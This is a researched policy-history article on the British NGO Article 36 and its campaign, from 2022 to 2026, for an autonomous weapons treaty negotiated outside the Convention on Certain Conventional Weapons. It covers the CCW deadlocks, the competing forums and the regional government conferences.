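# Article 36 and the effort to negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW, 2022–2026

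## Article 36, the CCW and the failures of 2021 and 2022

Article 36 is a small British non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. Since the start of 2022 it has argued that governments will not reach a treaty on autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and that willing states should negotiate one elsewhere. Once activated, these weapons use sensors to select and strike targets without further human intervention. The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty whose member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and take decisions only when no state objects.

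The organisation takes its name from article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That article requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, as the organisation explains in a notice on CharityJob. Writers on autonomous weapons use "Article 36" for both the organisation and the provision, which can be confusing because diplomats in Geneva also argue about weapon reviews.

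In September 2025 Article 36 listed nine people on its team page, two of them consultants. Most worked on explosive weapons in towns and cities. Richard Moyes, one of its two directors, was the only one whose current subjects included autonomous weapons. Moyes came to the issue from campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, and he promoted "meaningful human control" as the central term for the debate. Until 2024 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Elizabeth Minor, who worked on the subject with him in 2021 and 2022, no longer appears on the page.

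Article 36 exerts much of its influence through that coalition but is distinct from it. It was one of twelve groups that attended the Geneva talks of July 2022 under the coalition's banner, alongside much larger ones such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Its funders have included the foreign ministries of Austria, Norway and Switzerland, which all take part in the talks, as well as a British government arms control centre and the AI company DeepMind. Article 36 says its work is independent of its funders.

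### The treaty Article 36 wants

Moyes and Uldduz Sohrabi, then a colleague at Article 36, set out the proposal in February 2022 on the blog of Rethinking Security, a British network. They start with a deliberately wide scope that covers every weapon that uses a sensor to detect a target and automatically applies force to it. This includes weapons armies already have, from landmines, the most primitive case, to missile-defence systems such as the American Patriot and the Israeli Iron Dome. The treaty would address every weapon within this scope, but falling within it would not in itself make a weapon illegal.

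Within that scope, the treaty would ban two kinds of system. The first is any system that targets people directly, which Article 36 regards as an affront to human dignity. The second is any system that its users cannot meaningfully control because its behaviour is too unpredictable for them to judge the effects of switching it on. All other weapons within the scope would stay legal, but states would have "positive obligations" to design and use them so that people keep control in practice. Campaigners and diplomats call this combination of bans and obligations the two-track or two-tier approach.

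The Super aEgis II is a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DoDAAM. According to the developer, it can run fully autonomously, though users have so far deployed it only in a semi-autonomous mode for fear of mistakes. In the autonomous mode, its sensors find a target and the gun fires, so it falls within the treaty's scope. Because a sentry gun targets people, the first ban applies, however well its operators are trained. If a soldier has to decide on each shot, the gun no longer selects and strikes targets on its own, and it would presumably fall outside the treaty.

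A Patriot battery also finds its targets by sensor and can fire automatically, but the ban on targeting people does not cover it because it fires at missiles and aircraft. The remaining question is whether its crew controls it. *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), a statement to the Geneva talks, sets out two requirements for control. Operators must understand what will trigger an attack, including things they do not mean to hit. They must also limit the area and the time in which the system runs, so that they can make real legal judgements about what is there. A crew that knows which radar signals set off a launch, and allows automatic fire only over one sector for a set period, could keep using its Patriots under a duty to stay within those limits. If an upgrade left the crew unable to foresee what the battery would fire at, the second ban would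 apply.

Moyes and Sohrabi called the two-track approach the mainstream position by early 2022. But in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (2022), Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported growing support for the general structure and emerging consensus on only two points. The first was that rules should depend on how states use a weapon rather than on how autonomous it is. The second was that states should prohibit weapons they cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The second point adds little, since such use is already illegal.

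Article 36's own proposed bans go further, and delegations disagreed about them. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a similar limit on targeting people, and France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed whether it was legally feasible. France, Japan, Russia and the United States also argued that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance with it. So "mainstream" fairly describes the idea of combining bans with duties, but not the particular bans that Article 36 wants.

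### How the CCW decides

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention itself, which Hertwig (2022) dates to 10 October 1980, contains few rules about particular weapons. Those rules are in protocols, each a legally binding agreement on one type of weapon. Klare (2022) explains in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the convention had 125 member states at the end of 2021, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would have taken the form of a further protocol, like those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States adopted the last new protocol, on the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind, in 2003. Moyes and Sohrabi slightly overstated the gap when they wrote that the CCW had agreed no new rules for 20 years.

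The Group of Governmental Experts, open to all member states, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The Review Conference is the convention's main decision-making meeting, and states hold it about every five years. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces this interval to a suggestion by the first such conference. Its decisions include the expert group's mandate, which sets what the group may work on and for how many days. Without a mandate to negotiate, the group can discuss a treaty indefinitely without starting negotiations.

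Every stage requires consensus, from choosing the group's chair and adopting its report to renewing or widening its mandate and adopting a protocol. A state that dislikes the idea of a treaty can therefore withhold agreement, without having to persuade anyone or find allies. The others must then either cut the text down to what that state will accept or finish without an agreement.

Human Rights Watch (2022), another member of the coalition, gives three more reasons why the CCW stalls: its members lack a common purpose, it sets no deadlines, and some states threaten outsiders' participation. Having no deadlines probably makes the consensus rule worse, since a state that objects faces no consequences for the delay.

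### December 2021

The expert group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the December Review Conference. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that states first record their progress in a non-binding political declaration, then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" regulating these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) gives the draft's wording as a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". The term was usefully vague, since an instrument can be a treaty or something weaker, and the chair openly asked delegations for "constructive ambiguity".

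It did not work. Bruun records the objections in some detail:

- India, Turkey and the United States held that the declaration was premature and went too far. They wanted it to rest on language the group had already agreed, notably eleven general guiding principles from 2019.
- The United States, among others, worried that the word "instrument" pointed towards a binding treaty.
- Russia rejected the whole proposal and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate as it stood.
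- Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico objected from the other side, because a declaration that only repeated the guiding principles would ignore years of work.

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the chair's first draft, dated 22 November, and three more versions from 6 to 8 December. By the evening of 8 December, a few paragraphs were left. In one, the group noted that it had considered various proposals for conclusions and recommendations, "but no consensus was reached". The group recommended no future mandate. The chair's substantive text remained only in a summary under his own name, which did not commit any government to anything.

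The accounts differ on who was to blame. Bruun singles out Russia. Boulanin, in SIPRI's chapter of the same title on the following year, adds India and Cuba. Stop Killer Robots names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, while Moyes and Sohrabi call Russia the most vocal and list India, Israel and the United States after it. Only Russia appears in every account. The campaigners seem to count governments that refused to back treaty negotiations, while the SIPRI researchers seem to count those that blocked the text. That would explain why Western states appear more often in the campaigners' accounts. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and it was willing to support a non-binding manual.

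The Review Conference opened on 13 December without a recommendation. Article 36's *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations* (2021), a commentary published that week, predicted a weak mandate that most states would have rejected a week earlier but that diplomats could now present as a rescue. This is more or less what happened. States settled the text in private. Moyes said afterwards that a small group had "stitched up" the outcome at a weekend meeting. Boulanin also describes a deal made behind closed doors, though Bruun credits "informal consultations and political will" with saving the process. Under the new mandate, the expert group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group got ten days of meetings in 2022, half the previous year's number, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

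Few governments defended the result warmly. Ray Acheson followed the conference for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which also belongs to the coalition. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, quotes Austria's view that the argument that something is better than nothing was "not very convincing" on such an urgent issue. The American delegation answered that disappointment is not the same as failure, and that multilateral diplomacy consists of staying at the table despite disagreement. Sixteen states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom", but none of them proposed removing it.

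### July 2022

Ten weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the expert group's first session of 2022 opened within two weeks. Russia asked to postpone it, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Delegations spent two days on whether and how to meet. The new chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, then switched the rest of the week to an informal format in which the rules of procedure did not apply, which let states discuss substance but not make decisions.

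Governments used the following months fairly well, submitting ten written proposals. One, from eleven states including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, was a complete draft protocol. Others, led by the United States and the United Kingdom, set out good practices and explained existing law.

For the final session, from 25 to 29 July, Damico drafted a short text based on what the proposals had in common. It contained the two parts of human control described above, an understanding of the system and limits on where and how long it runs, and it treated systems that cannot meet legal obligations as ones to prohibit. Moyes welcomed those paragraphs on 26 July but objected to an introductory one that called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the issue. States had called it only "an" appropriate forum in the 2019 guiding principles, and the change would have weakened the case for negotiating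 elsewhere. He said the CCW's work since 2019 had not "merited the upgrade". The new wording came from a joint paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

Boulanin says the Russian delegation raised one point of procedure after another, often about the presence of civil society groups, with occasional support from Cuba and India. This used up the time for detailed discussion. Delegations removed most of the chair's original language before the group adopted a report on the last day.

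Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) attributes the result to Russia, which "effectively vetoed any progress". The paper also criticises Norway, the Netherlands and Germany, whose dispute over "the" forum took half a day and failed to win American support. It asks whether it was worth spending over $300,000 on meetings where states could agree only that they had met.

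The official record supports most of this. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the options that delegations had put forward, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, but the group chose none of them. Its main recommendation was to "intensify" the same work. The group did agree that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, and that the people who plan and carry out attacks must obey humanitarian law, but both points restate existing law.

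Consensus reports do not name objectors, so the claim that Russia was to blame rests on observers' accounts. Boulanin supports this claim but adds that Russia had some help from Cuba and, to a lesser extent, India, and that exchanges among the other delegations were generally constructive. States' positions had moved closer over the year, and even the United States accepted that its proposals and a two-tier approach were not necessarily incompatible.

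Article 36 had reached its view of the CCW six months earlier. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2022) reviewed the December conference in *Article 36 Podcast episode 8*, released on 25 January. Minor predicted that the new mandate would produce the same dynamic, as it did in July. She thought the CCW ought to be the right place, because states had created it to add protocols on difficult weapons. She also valued its discussions, because two years earlier most of the people in the room had been unfamiliar with the two-track structure. But she no longer expected the CCW to turn any of those discussions into law.

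Moyes said more bluntly that the CCW had staged "a demonstration of its inability to make progress". He was talking about whether it could produce a treaty, and he saw no reason to wait for further proof that it couldn't. His remark would be too sweeping as a judgement on everything the forum might do, since its expert group agreed by consensus on elements of an instrument in 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Moyes said he was disgusted by the December meeting but not disheartened. States that wanted a treaty could now cite the meeting as grounds for negotiating one elsewhere.

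## The case for another forum, and the case against

Article 36 has made much the same argument for leaving the CCW since January 2022:

- The states that object to a treaty will not change their minds, so the CCW cannot produce one.
- Most other states already agree on an outline of the rules.
- A treaty can influence even the states that refuse to join it.
- The states that want a treaty should therefore negotiate it among themselves, under rules that rule out a veto.

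In the podcast by Minor and colleagues, Moyes said some objectors had made their refusal so clear that nobody could pretend they wanted an agreement. He also thought Russia wanted to weaken international rule-making in general, because at the December 2021 conference its delegation had objected to established language on a range of other weapons. If so, better drafting would not win it over. Minor (2023) gives the fullest written version of the case in *Laws for LAWS*, where she expected no meaningful legal or political outcome from the CCW for "the foreseeable future". The case is convincing about Russia but less so about undecided governments. Minor cites a count of 86 states in favour of a treaty, 11 against and 36 with no clear position, and the last group included several NATO members whose positions could still shift.

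Her evidence for an agreed outline comes from the proposals that states made in 2022. Even the American-led paper, which rejected a treaty, recommended limits on targets, duration and area that resemble the obligations Article 36 wants. In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement at the UN for 70 states that endorsed a mix of prohibitions and regulations. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) acknowledges that Austria got so many states to join by leaving open whether the result had to be a legal instrument. Minor warns against overstating how much the states agreed on.

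The claim about states that stay outside the treaty matters most, because Article 36 expects some of the main developers to be among them. Minor argues that a treaty would give other governments a reference point for their own policies, and that outsiders would face more scrutiny for departing from it. She writes that norms will develop in any case, and that without a treaty the few states at the forefront of the technology will shape them. Moyes went further and suggested that Russia, the United States, China and India partly want limits imposed from outside, because none of them gains from an arms race in weapons it can't control. Little in their conduct at the CCW supports this, though it may describe their interests.

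### How the preferred route changed

In January 2022 Moyes thought that either the UN General Assembly could start negotiations or willing states could convene a freestanding process outside the UN and set their own rules. He said the choice belonged to the states that would lead, but he thought it had to be a freestanding process. Shortly before the CCW's meeting that November, Article 36 accepted either route and urged states to pick one in 2023, but they didn't. In a February 2023 paper, Minor also left the question open and advised governments not to be "wedded to a particular forum".

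Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), a statement Minor delivered to the expert group that August, asked states to use "all available forums" but singled out the General Assembly. She cited the interest in the subject there and the Assembly's universal membership. The statement no longer mentioned a freestanding process. Minor did not explain why, but no government had launched one, while the General Assembly had already passed a resolution on autonomous weapons.

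Soon after the December 2021 conference, the political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (World Politics Review) that campaigners cannot convene treaty negotiations themselves. They need a government with the commitment and the money to host them, as Canada did for landmines and Norway and Ireland did for cluster munitions. Carpenter named Austria, New Zealand and Germany among the candidates and expected one to come forward soon.

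### The routes compared

| Route | Who convenes it | Who may take part | Decision rule | Who tends to stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestanding process | A lead government and a core group | States that endorse the goal | Two-thirds majority on substance | China, Russia and often the United States |
| General Assembly | A majority of voting UN members | All UN members | Two-thirds majority on substance, in the nuclear case | In the nuclear case, all nuclear-armed states |
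| CCW by consensus | Member states, if none objects | Member states, with others observing | Consensus | Few: the main military powers attend |
| CCW by majority request | The UN Secretary-General, if most member states agree | All states | Possibly consensus | Unknown |

Both freestanding treaties followed CCW conferences that had disappointed supporters of a ban. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how they were negotiated. In October 1996 Canada hosted 75 states in Ottawa, all of which had first endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a landmine ban. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. To negotiate the final text in Oslo in September 1997, governments had to sign a second declaration committing them to the goal and the deadline, and others could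 only observe. The United States took part and sought a geographic exception and looser definitions, but got neither. It never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which 121 states signed that December.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. It announced its plan on the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference. The process began with 46 states in February 2007, and 107 adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008. The core group wrote the drafts itself, whereas UN negotiators often put every competing proposal into the text in brackets, which gives opponents a lot to argue over. Neither process held a vote under its two-thirds rule, but Human Rights Watch argues that the prospect of one made delegations more willing to compromise. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the cluster munition talks, though more than half of the states with stockpiles took part.

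States negotiated the nuclear ban treaty through the UN General Assembly. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and a UN working group, 123 states voted in 2016 to convene negotiations, which took four weeks in 2017. Any UN member could attend without endorsing the goal, but the nuclear-armed states chose to stay away. The Netherlands attended and challenged the final text, which would have been enough to stop the treaty under a consensus rule. The UN setting also had a disadvantage for groups like Article 36, because governments excluded campaigners and the Red Cross from the last drafting meetings.

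Officials disagree about whether to follow the model of the nuclear ban treaty. For the SIPRI study *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard and Goussac interviewed government representatives from every UN region. A few favoured the model. Others thought that states had drafted the nuclear treaty hastily and neglected the interests of other countries as well as the nuclear powers. Most saw a process outside the UN as unlikely or undesirable until states had exhausted every option within it. In response to concerns about legitimacy, Human Rights Watch points out that the Mine Ban Treaty, which was negotiated outside the UN, had 164 parties in 2022, compared with 126 for the CCW.

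Stop Killer Robots has since raised a way to vote inside the CCW. Its briefing for the November 2026 Review Conference, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), points to article 8 of the convention, under which any member state can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the other member states for their views. If a majority agrees, now at least 65, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Minor, by then the coalition's head of policy, is the contact for the briefing, which repeats her earlier advice that the route matters less than getting started.

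Blanchard and Goussac explain that the CCW's rules generally require states to adopt decisions by consensus, as they adopted the convention itself. If that also applied to such a conference, a majority could open negotiations, but a single state could still block the protocol at the end.

### What opponents say

A treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the states developing these weapons. This is the most serious objection, and some governments that want rules share it. The Dutch government has a mandate to seek international limits but, according to Minor, has stressed that they will not work without "major military powers". Some officials who spoke to Blanchard and Goussac did not want their countries to accept limits that adversaries reject. This concern can be strong enough to make states leave a treaty they have already joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania,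 Poland and Ukraine cited security when they announced that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

Minor concedes that some leading developers will stay out but says this is normal in weapons law. Human Rights Watch offers the best supporting evidence. By 2022 there had been no reports of any party to the cluster munitions convention using the weapons since its adoption, and many of the 47 countries that held stocks but had not joined were phasing them out.

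The cluster munitions precedent is only partly helpful. Cluster munitions are recognisable and leave identifiable victims, but an outsider will often struggle to tell whether a drone or its operator selected the target. Minor accepts that it is hard to identify when practice crosses a line, and it is difficult to shame a government without knowing that. A treaty would probably do more to settle the policies of the mid-sized military powers that joined than to restrain Russia.

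Opponents also argue that a second forum would split the work. On 12 May 2025, at UN consultations in New York, Australia delivered a joint statement for 21 states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The states said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards", and that the group offered the best chance of an outcome every state could accept. Diplomats also have limited time, and two forums could produce contradictory rules.

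Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) names the United Kingdom as one of the statement's leaders and says the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the issue outside Geneva. That is too harsh on some of the 21 signatories. Nine of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, declared four months later that they were ready to negotiate in the CCW, so they at least were not using loyalty to the forum as an excuse for doing nothing. Human Rights Watch gives a better reply, pointing out that negotiating elsewhere does not stop the CCW's work. The two processes could even help each other, with talks in Geneva supplying technical detail and talks in New York bringing in more countries and adding pressure.

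Some governments see no need for new law. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) made a moderate version of this case in the joint paper that called the CCW "the appropriate forum". They wrote that weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are already "de facto prohibited", and that each state need only put this into practice through weapon reviews, training and rules for operators. Russia, India and the United States have added that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties, and Russia's delegation said that machines do not panic.

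Relying on existing law is difficult because states disagree about how much human control it requires. The seven proposed to outlaw weapons operating "completely outside human control" and a responsible chain of command. This ban may not cover any weapon a government would want, and one official told Blanchard and Goussac that a ban on "non-existent" weapons would be unacceptable. For other systems, the seven wanted operators to understand how a weapon behaves and commanders to limit its area and time of operation, much as Article 36 does. The dispute with these states was mainly over whether to make such limits binding. Existing law also leaves gaps that a national checklist would not close. Human Rights Watch notes that humanitarian law deals mostly with how states use weapons, while a treaty could also govern their development and production.

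The last objection is that another forum would lack some of the CCW's military expertise. The May 2025 statement praised the expert group's "military, technical, and legal expertise", and officials told Blanchard and Goussac that its discussions were already influencing national policies on developing and buying these weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that any state could attend negotiations elsewhere, and that supporters of a treaty take security seriously because they fear an arms race. This only partly answers the objection, because the CCW is valuable for including armed forces that know the technology and see a use for it, and some of their governments would not attend another process. The text they have helped to write can still be used elsewhere, and Blanchard and Goussac recommend that states build on it in whichever forum they choose.

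### The rolling text

The rolling text is the best evidence that the CCW was still useful. In 2023 member states gave the expert group a new mandate to work out the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the points on which delegations seemed to agree in the rolling text, which he revised after each round of talks.

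The July 2024 version described autonomous weapons much as Article 36 does, but excluded mines. It banned the use of such systems where their effects could not be anticipated and controlled as humanitarian law requires. It also required states to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation, and to prevent a system from changing its own mission without human judgement. A Patriot crew restricted to one sector for a set period would already follow several of these rules.

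Article 36 worked on the CCW's draft text while arguing for another forum. Moyes and Sohrabi had written in 2022 that the CCW was still a good place for states to build the partnerships they would need elsewhere. In Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), Minor and Moyes went through the draft line by line to help delegations prepare talking points. They liked its brevity, its link between human control and legal compliance, and its limits on time and area.

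They also found large gaps. The draft had no ban on systems that target people, and it did not deal with human rights law, which matters when states use these weapons outside armed conflict. A later briefing, Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, added that the draft still did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects. Even so, Article 36 thought states could and should use the draft as the basis for a treaty.

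By September 2025 Article 36 apparently accepted that negotiations might have to begin without its most important ban, on anti-personnel systems. It called their omission critical but "unlikely to be resolved in the near term", and still wanted states to go ahead. Changing forum would not necessarily have solved this, because France and Switzerland, which supported negotiating on the text, had earlier questioned whether a limit on targeting people was legally feasible.

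Support for the text grew quickly. On 5 September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states, three of them CCW observers, that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 included six of the seven countries behind the 2022 paper; the seventh, the Netherlands, was chairing the group. WILPF (2026), the women's league Acheson reported for, says the number of supporters rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, as a group of African states and others joined. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 by 4 September. Of these, 70 were CCW members, more than the 65 needed for a conference under article 8.

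The 70 might not all vote for one. The Brazilian statement referred to negotiations "within the CCW", and Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument. Their declarations also referred to versions of the text up to the start of the final session, before the last round of changes.

The growth in support still counts against part of Article 36's case. In August 2024 it expected that many useful parts of the text would not "survive the week". Two years later the text was still the basis of the group's work, which ended in the consensus recorded in the United Nations transcript. Drafting in the CCW went better than Article 36 had expected, and several European governments that had once preferred national measures came to support negotiations.

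In a November 2025 working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) called the CCW "the best forum" and the rolling text a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", without mentioning negotiations. Article 36 complained that British diplomats had defended the CCW in New York but stayed silent in Geneva, when they could have helped it move forward. The British position makes sense if the aim is guidance on existing law, which the UK had proposed in 2022. But it gives governments that want a treaty no reason to keep waiting for the CCW.

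Article 36 was less concerned about Britain's silence than about a veto. In the same commentary, the group wrote that it was "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would block a move to negotiations, or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the move in November 2026.

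## Government conferences from Belén to Vienna

A government that wants to discuss autonomous weapons outside the CCW can hold a conference without anyone's consent and invite states that never joined the convention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, counts 66 such states among the UN's members in *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). The host can also ask its guests to put a shared aim in writing, and those who agree may become a group that later sponsors negotiations. But such a text is not binding, and negotiations begin only if governments have come to negotiate, as they had in Oslo in 1997. Governments held six conferences on autonomous weapons between February 2023 and April 2024, none of which was a negotiation.

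### The 70 states

Before the first of these conferences, Austria assembled 70 states behind a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it read to the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee on 21 October 2022. The states saw an "urgent need" for "appropriate rules and measures", such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints. This list was broad enough that governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept it.

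The 70 states also noted growing agreement on banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others. They wanted people to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement". This phrase combined three terms that rival camps had preferred, and the 70 admitted that states might understand the terms differently. They supported internationally agreed rules and limits "where appropriate and necessary".

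As Article 36 pointed out, the drafters also avoided saying whether the CCW was the only way forward. If anything, the wording favoured the CCW talks in Geneva. The signatories praised the expert group's work and asked the UN Secretary-General to urge states to reach an outcome there. Their request that all UN members, not just the CCW's, give the issue more attention came only near the end.

Signing required very little of states that opposed a treaty. In August 2024 the Future of Life Institute listed ten states as opposed to new international law on autonomous weapons. Six of them had signed: Australia, Estonia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four, India, Israel, Poland and Russia, had not.

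Article 36 considered the grouping more important than the wording, which it knew was weak. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which wanted a treaty, had endorsed the text alongside many NATO governments that had so far avoided the idea. Article 36 thought this overcame some of the bloc behaviour that had become usual in the CCW. It wanted the 70 governments to refine the content of a treaty in Geneva during 2023 and build on their agreement at meetings elsewhere. But the group later disagreed about the forum. Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, all among the 70, joined the May 2025 statement against a process outside the expert group.

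### The Belén Communiqué

The 70 states had welcomed Costa Rica's plan for a regional conference, which took place on 23 and 24 February 2023. Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) gives the venue as Belén de Heredia, near the capital, San José. The government organised the conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch call it the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons.

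Thirteen countries from outside the region sent observers, including the United States, Russia, France, Germany and Japan. China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom did not. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, both argued for a treaty.

In the preamble to their communiqué, the Latin American and Caribbean governments called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", using a term Moyes had promoted. They based their concerns on human rights law and humanitarian law, including the Martens Clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience. They wanted the international community to respond by "developing and strengthening" the law.

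The operative part contains four undertakings, which The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* sets out in close paraphrase. The governments would:

- work together towards the "urgent negotiation" of a binding international instrument that would both ban and regulate autonomy in weapons systems;
- take an active part in advancing common positions and the negotiations themselves;
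- strengthen their cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academics;
- keep talking among themselves, with a view to recommendations they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

The first undertaking goes well beyond the 70-state statement because it specifies a binding instrument and calls for negotiations. Yet its wording was mild. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), a statement to the CCW two weeks later, says the states "collectively acknowledged the need for" urgent negotiation. Campaigners preferred to call it a pledge. The governments set no date, named no host and did not say where the negotiations should take place.

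Sources disagree on how many states endorsed the communiqué. A press release from New Zealand campaigners, Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), lists 29 participating states from the region but says 33 issued the call. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) gives 32. The region has 33 independent states, so the press release's figure seems to count all of them, including those that did not attend. The four missing from its list of participants are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Docherty and Wareham are less exact, saying "over 30" and "nearly every country".

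Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) gives the number of states as 33 and welcomes the result of the Belén conference because it "normalises political work on the issue outside the CCW". The conference also brought in Caribbean states that were not parties to the convention, and Article 36 thought other regions could copy it. The organisation acknowledged that the communiqué had no "specific roadmap".

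"Normalises" is a fair word, but the governments had not abandoned the CCW. They named it as a place to take their recommendations, and several had co-sponsored the 2022 draft protocol. The region had agreed to seek a treaty but had not settled where to negotiate it. At the conference, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed also using other bodies, such as the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Argentina, which also attended, told the UN Secretary-General in May 2024 that the CCW was "the appropriate forum", though discussion elsewhere might be useful.

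A week before Belén, the Netherlands and South Korea held a conference in The Hague on responsible military AI. It ended in a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed, according to the Dutch government. The United States proposed a political declaration on good practice at the conference. Neither text contained a demand for new law. Governments that preferred voluntary standards could evidently use conferences as effectively as those that wanted a treaty, and they attracted more endorsements.

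Belén's supporters followed it up within their own region. In March 2023 the Ibero-American Summit, which brings together Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, adopted a communiqué that repeated Belén's four undertakings almost word for word. It covered 22 countries, including Andorra, Portugal and Spain. Eight months earlier, Spain had been one of the seven European countries that preferred to leave the matter to national measures. The ICRC's director for the Americas also counted a resolution of the Organization of American States and two Central American texts among that year's developments.

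### Four more meetings

Governments held four smaller conferences before Vienna, and two of them produced a text.

- **Luxembourg, 25–26 April 2023.** Experts stressed the need for meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of conference texts includes none from this meeting.
- **Port of Spain, September 2023.** The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration calling for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted 15 states behind it. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the community's crime and security agency organised the meeting, with the campaign as a partner. The declaration reflects this in its concern that criminals and terrorist groups could get hold of the weapons.
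- **Manila, December 2023.** The Philippines invited Indo-Pacific governments to three panels on the technology, its legal and ethical problems, and possible responses. These included the draft CCW protocol that the Philippines supported, as the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs notes in *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks*. There appears to have been no joint text.
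- **Freetown, April 2024.** Sierra Leone hosted the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In the Freetown Communiqué, the participants called for "new legally binding rules".

Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) credits such meetings with "expanding participation beyond the traditional arms control fora". The Port of Spain declaration is the clearest example, because in it Caribbean governments raised armed crime, a problem in their own region that had received little attention in Geneva. The United Nations General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), resolution 78/241, acknowledged the meetings in Costa Rica and Luxembourg.

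### Vienna

Austria then invited countries worldwide to "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation", held in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. Austria (2024) reported that over 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, and called it the largest global gathering so far on the issue. It did not name the states, so it is unclear how many of the main military powers came.

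The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened the Vienna conference, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who now works on the risks of technology, gave the keynote. The first panel discussed whether humans were losing control. Schallenberg sat on it with the ICRC's president and the foreign minister of Bangladesh, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024).

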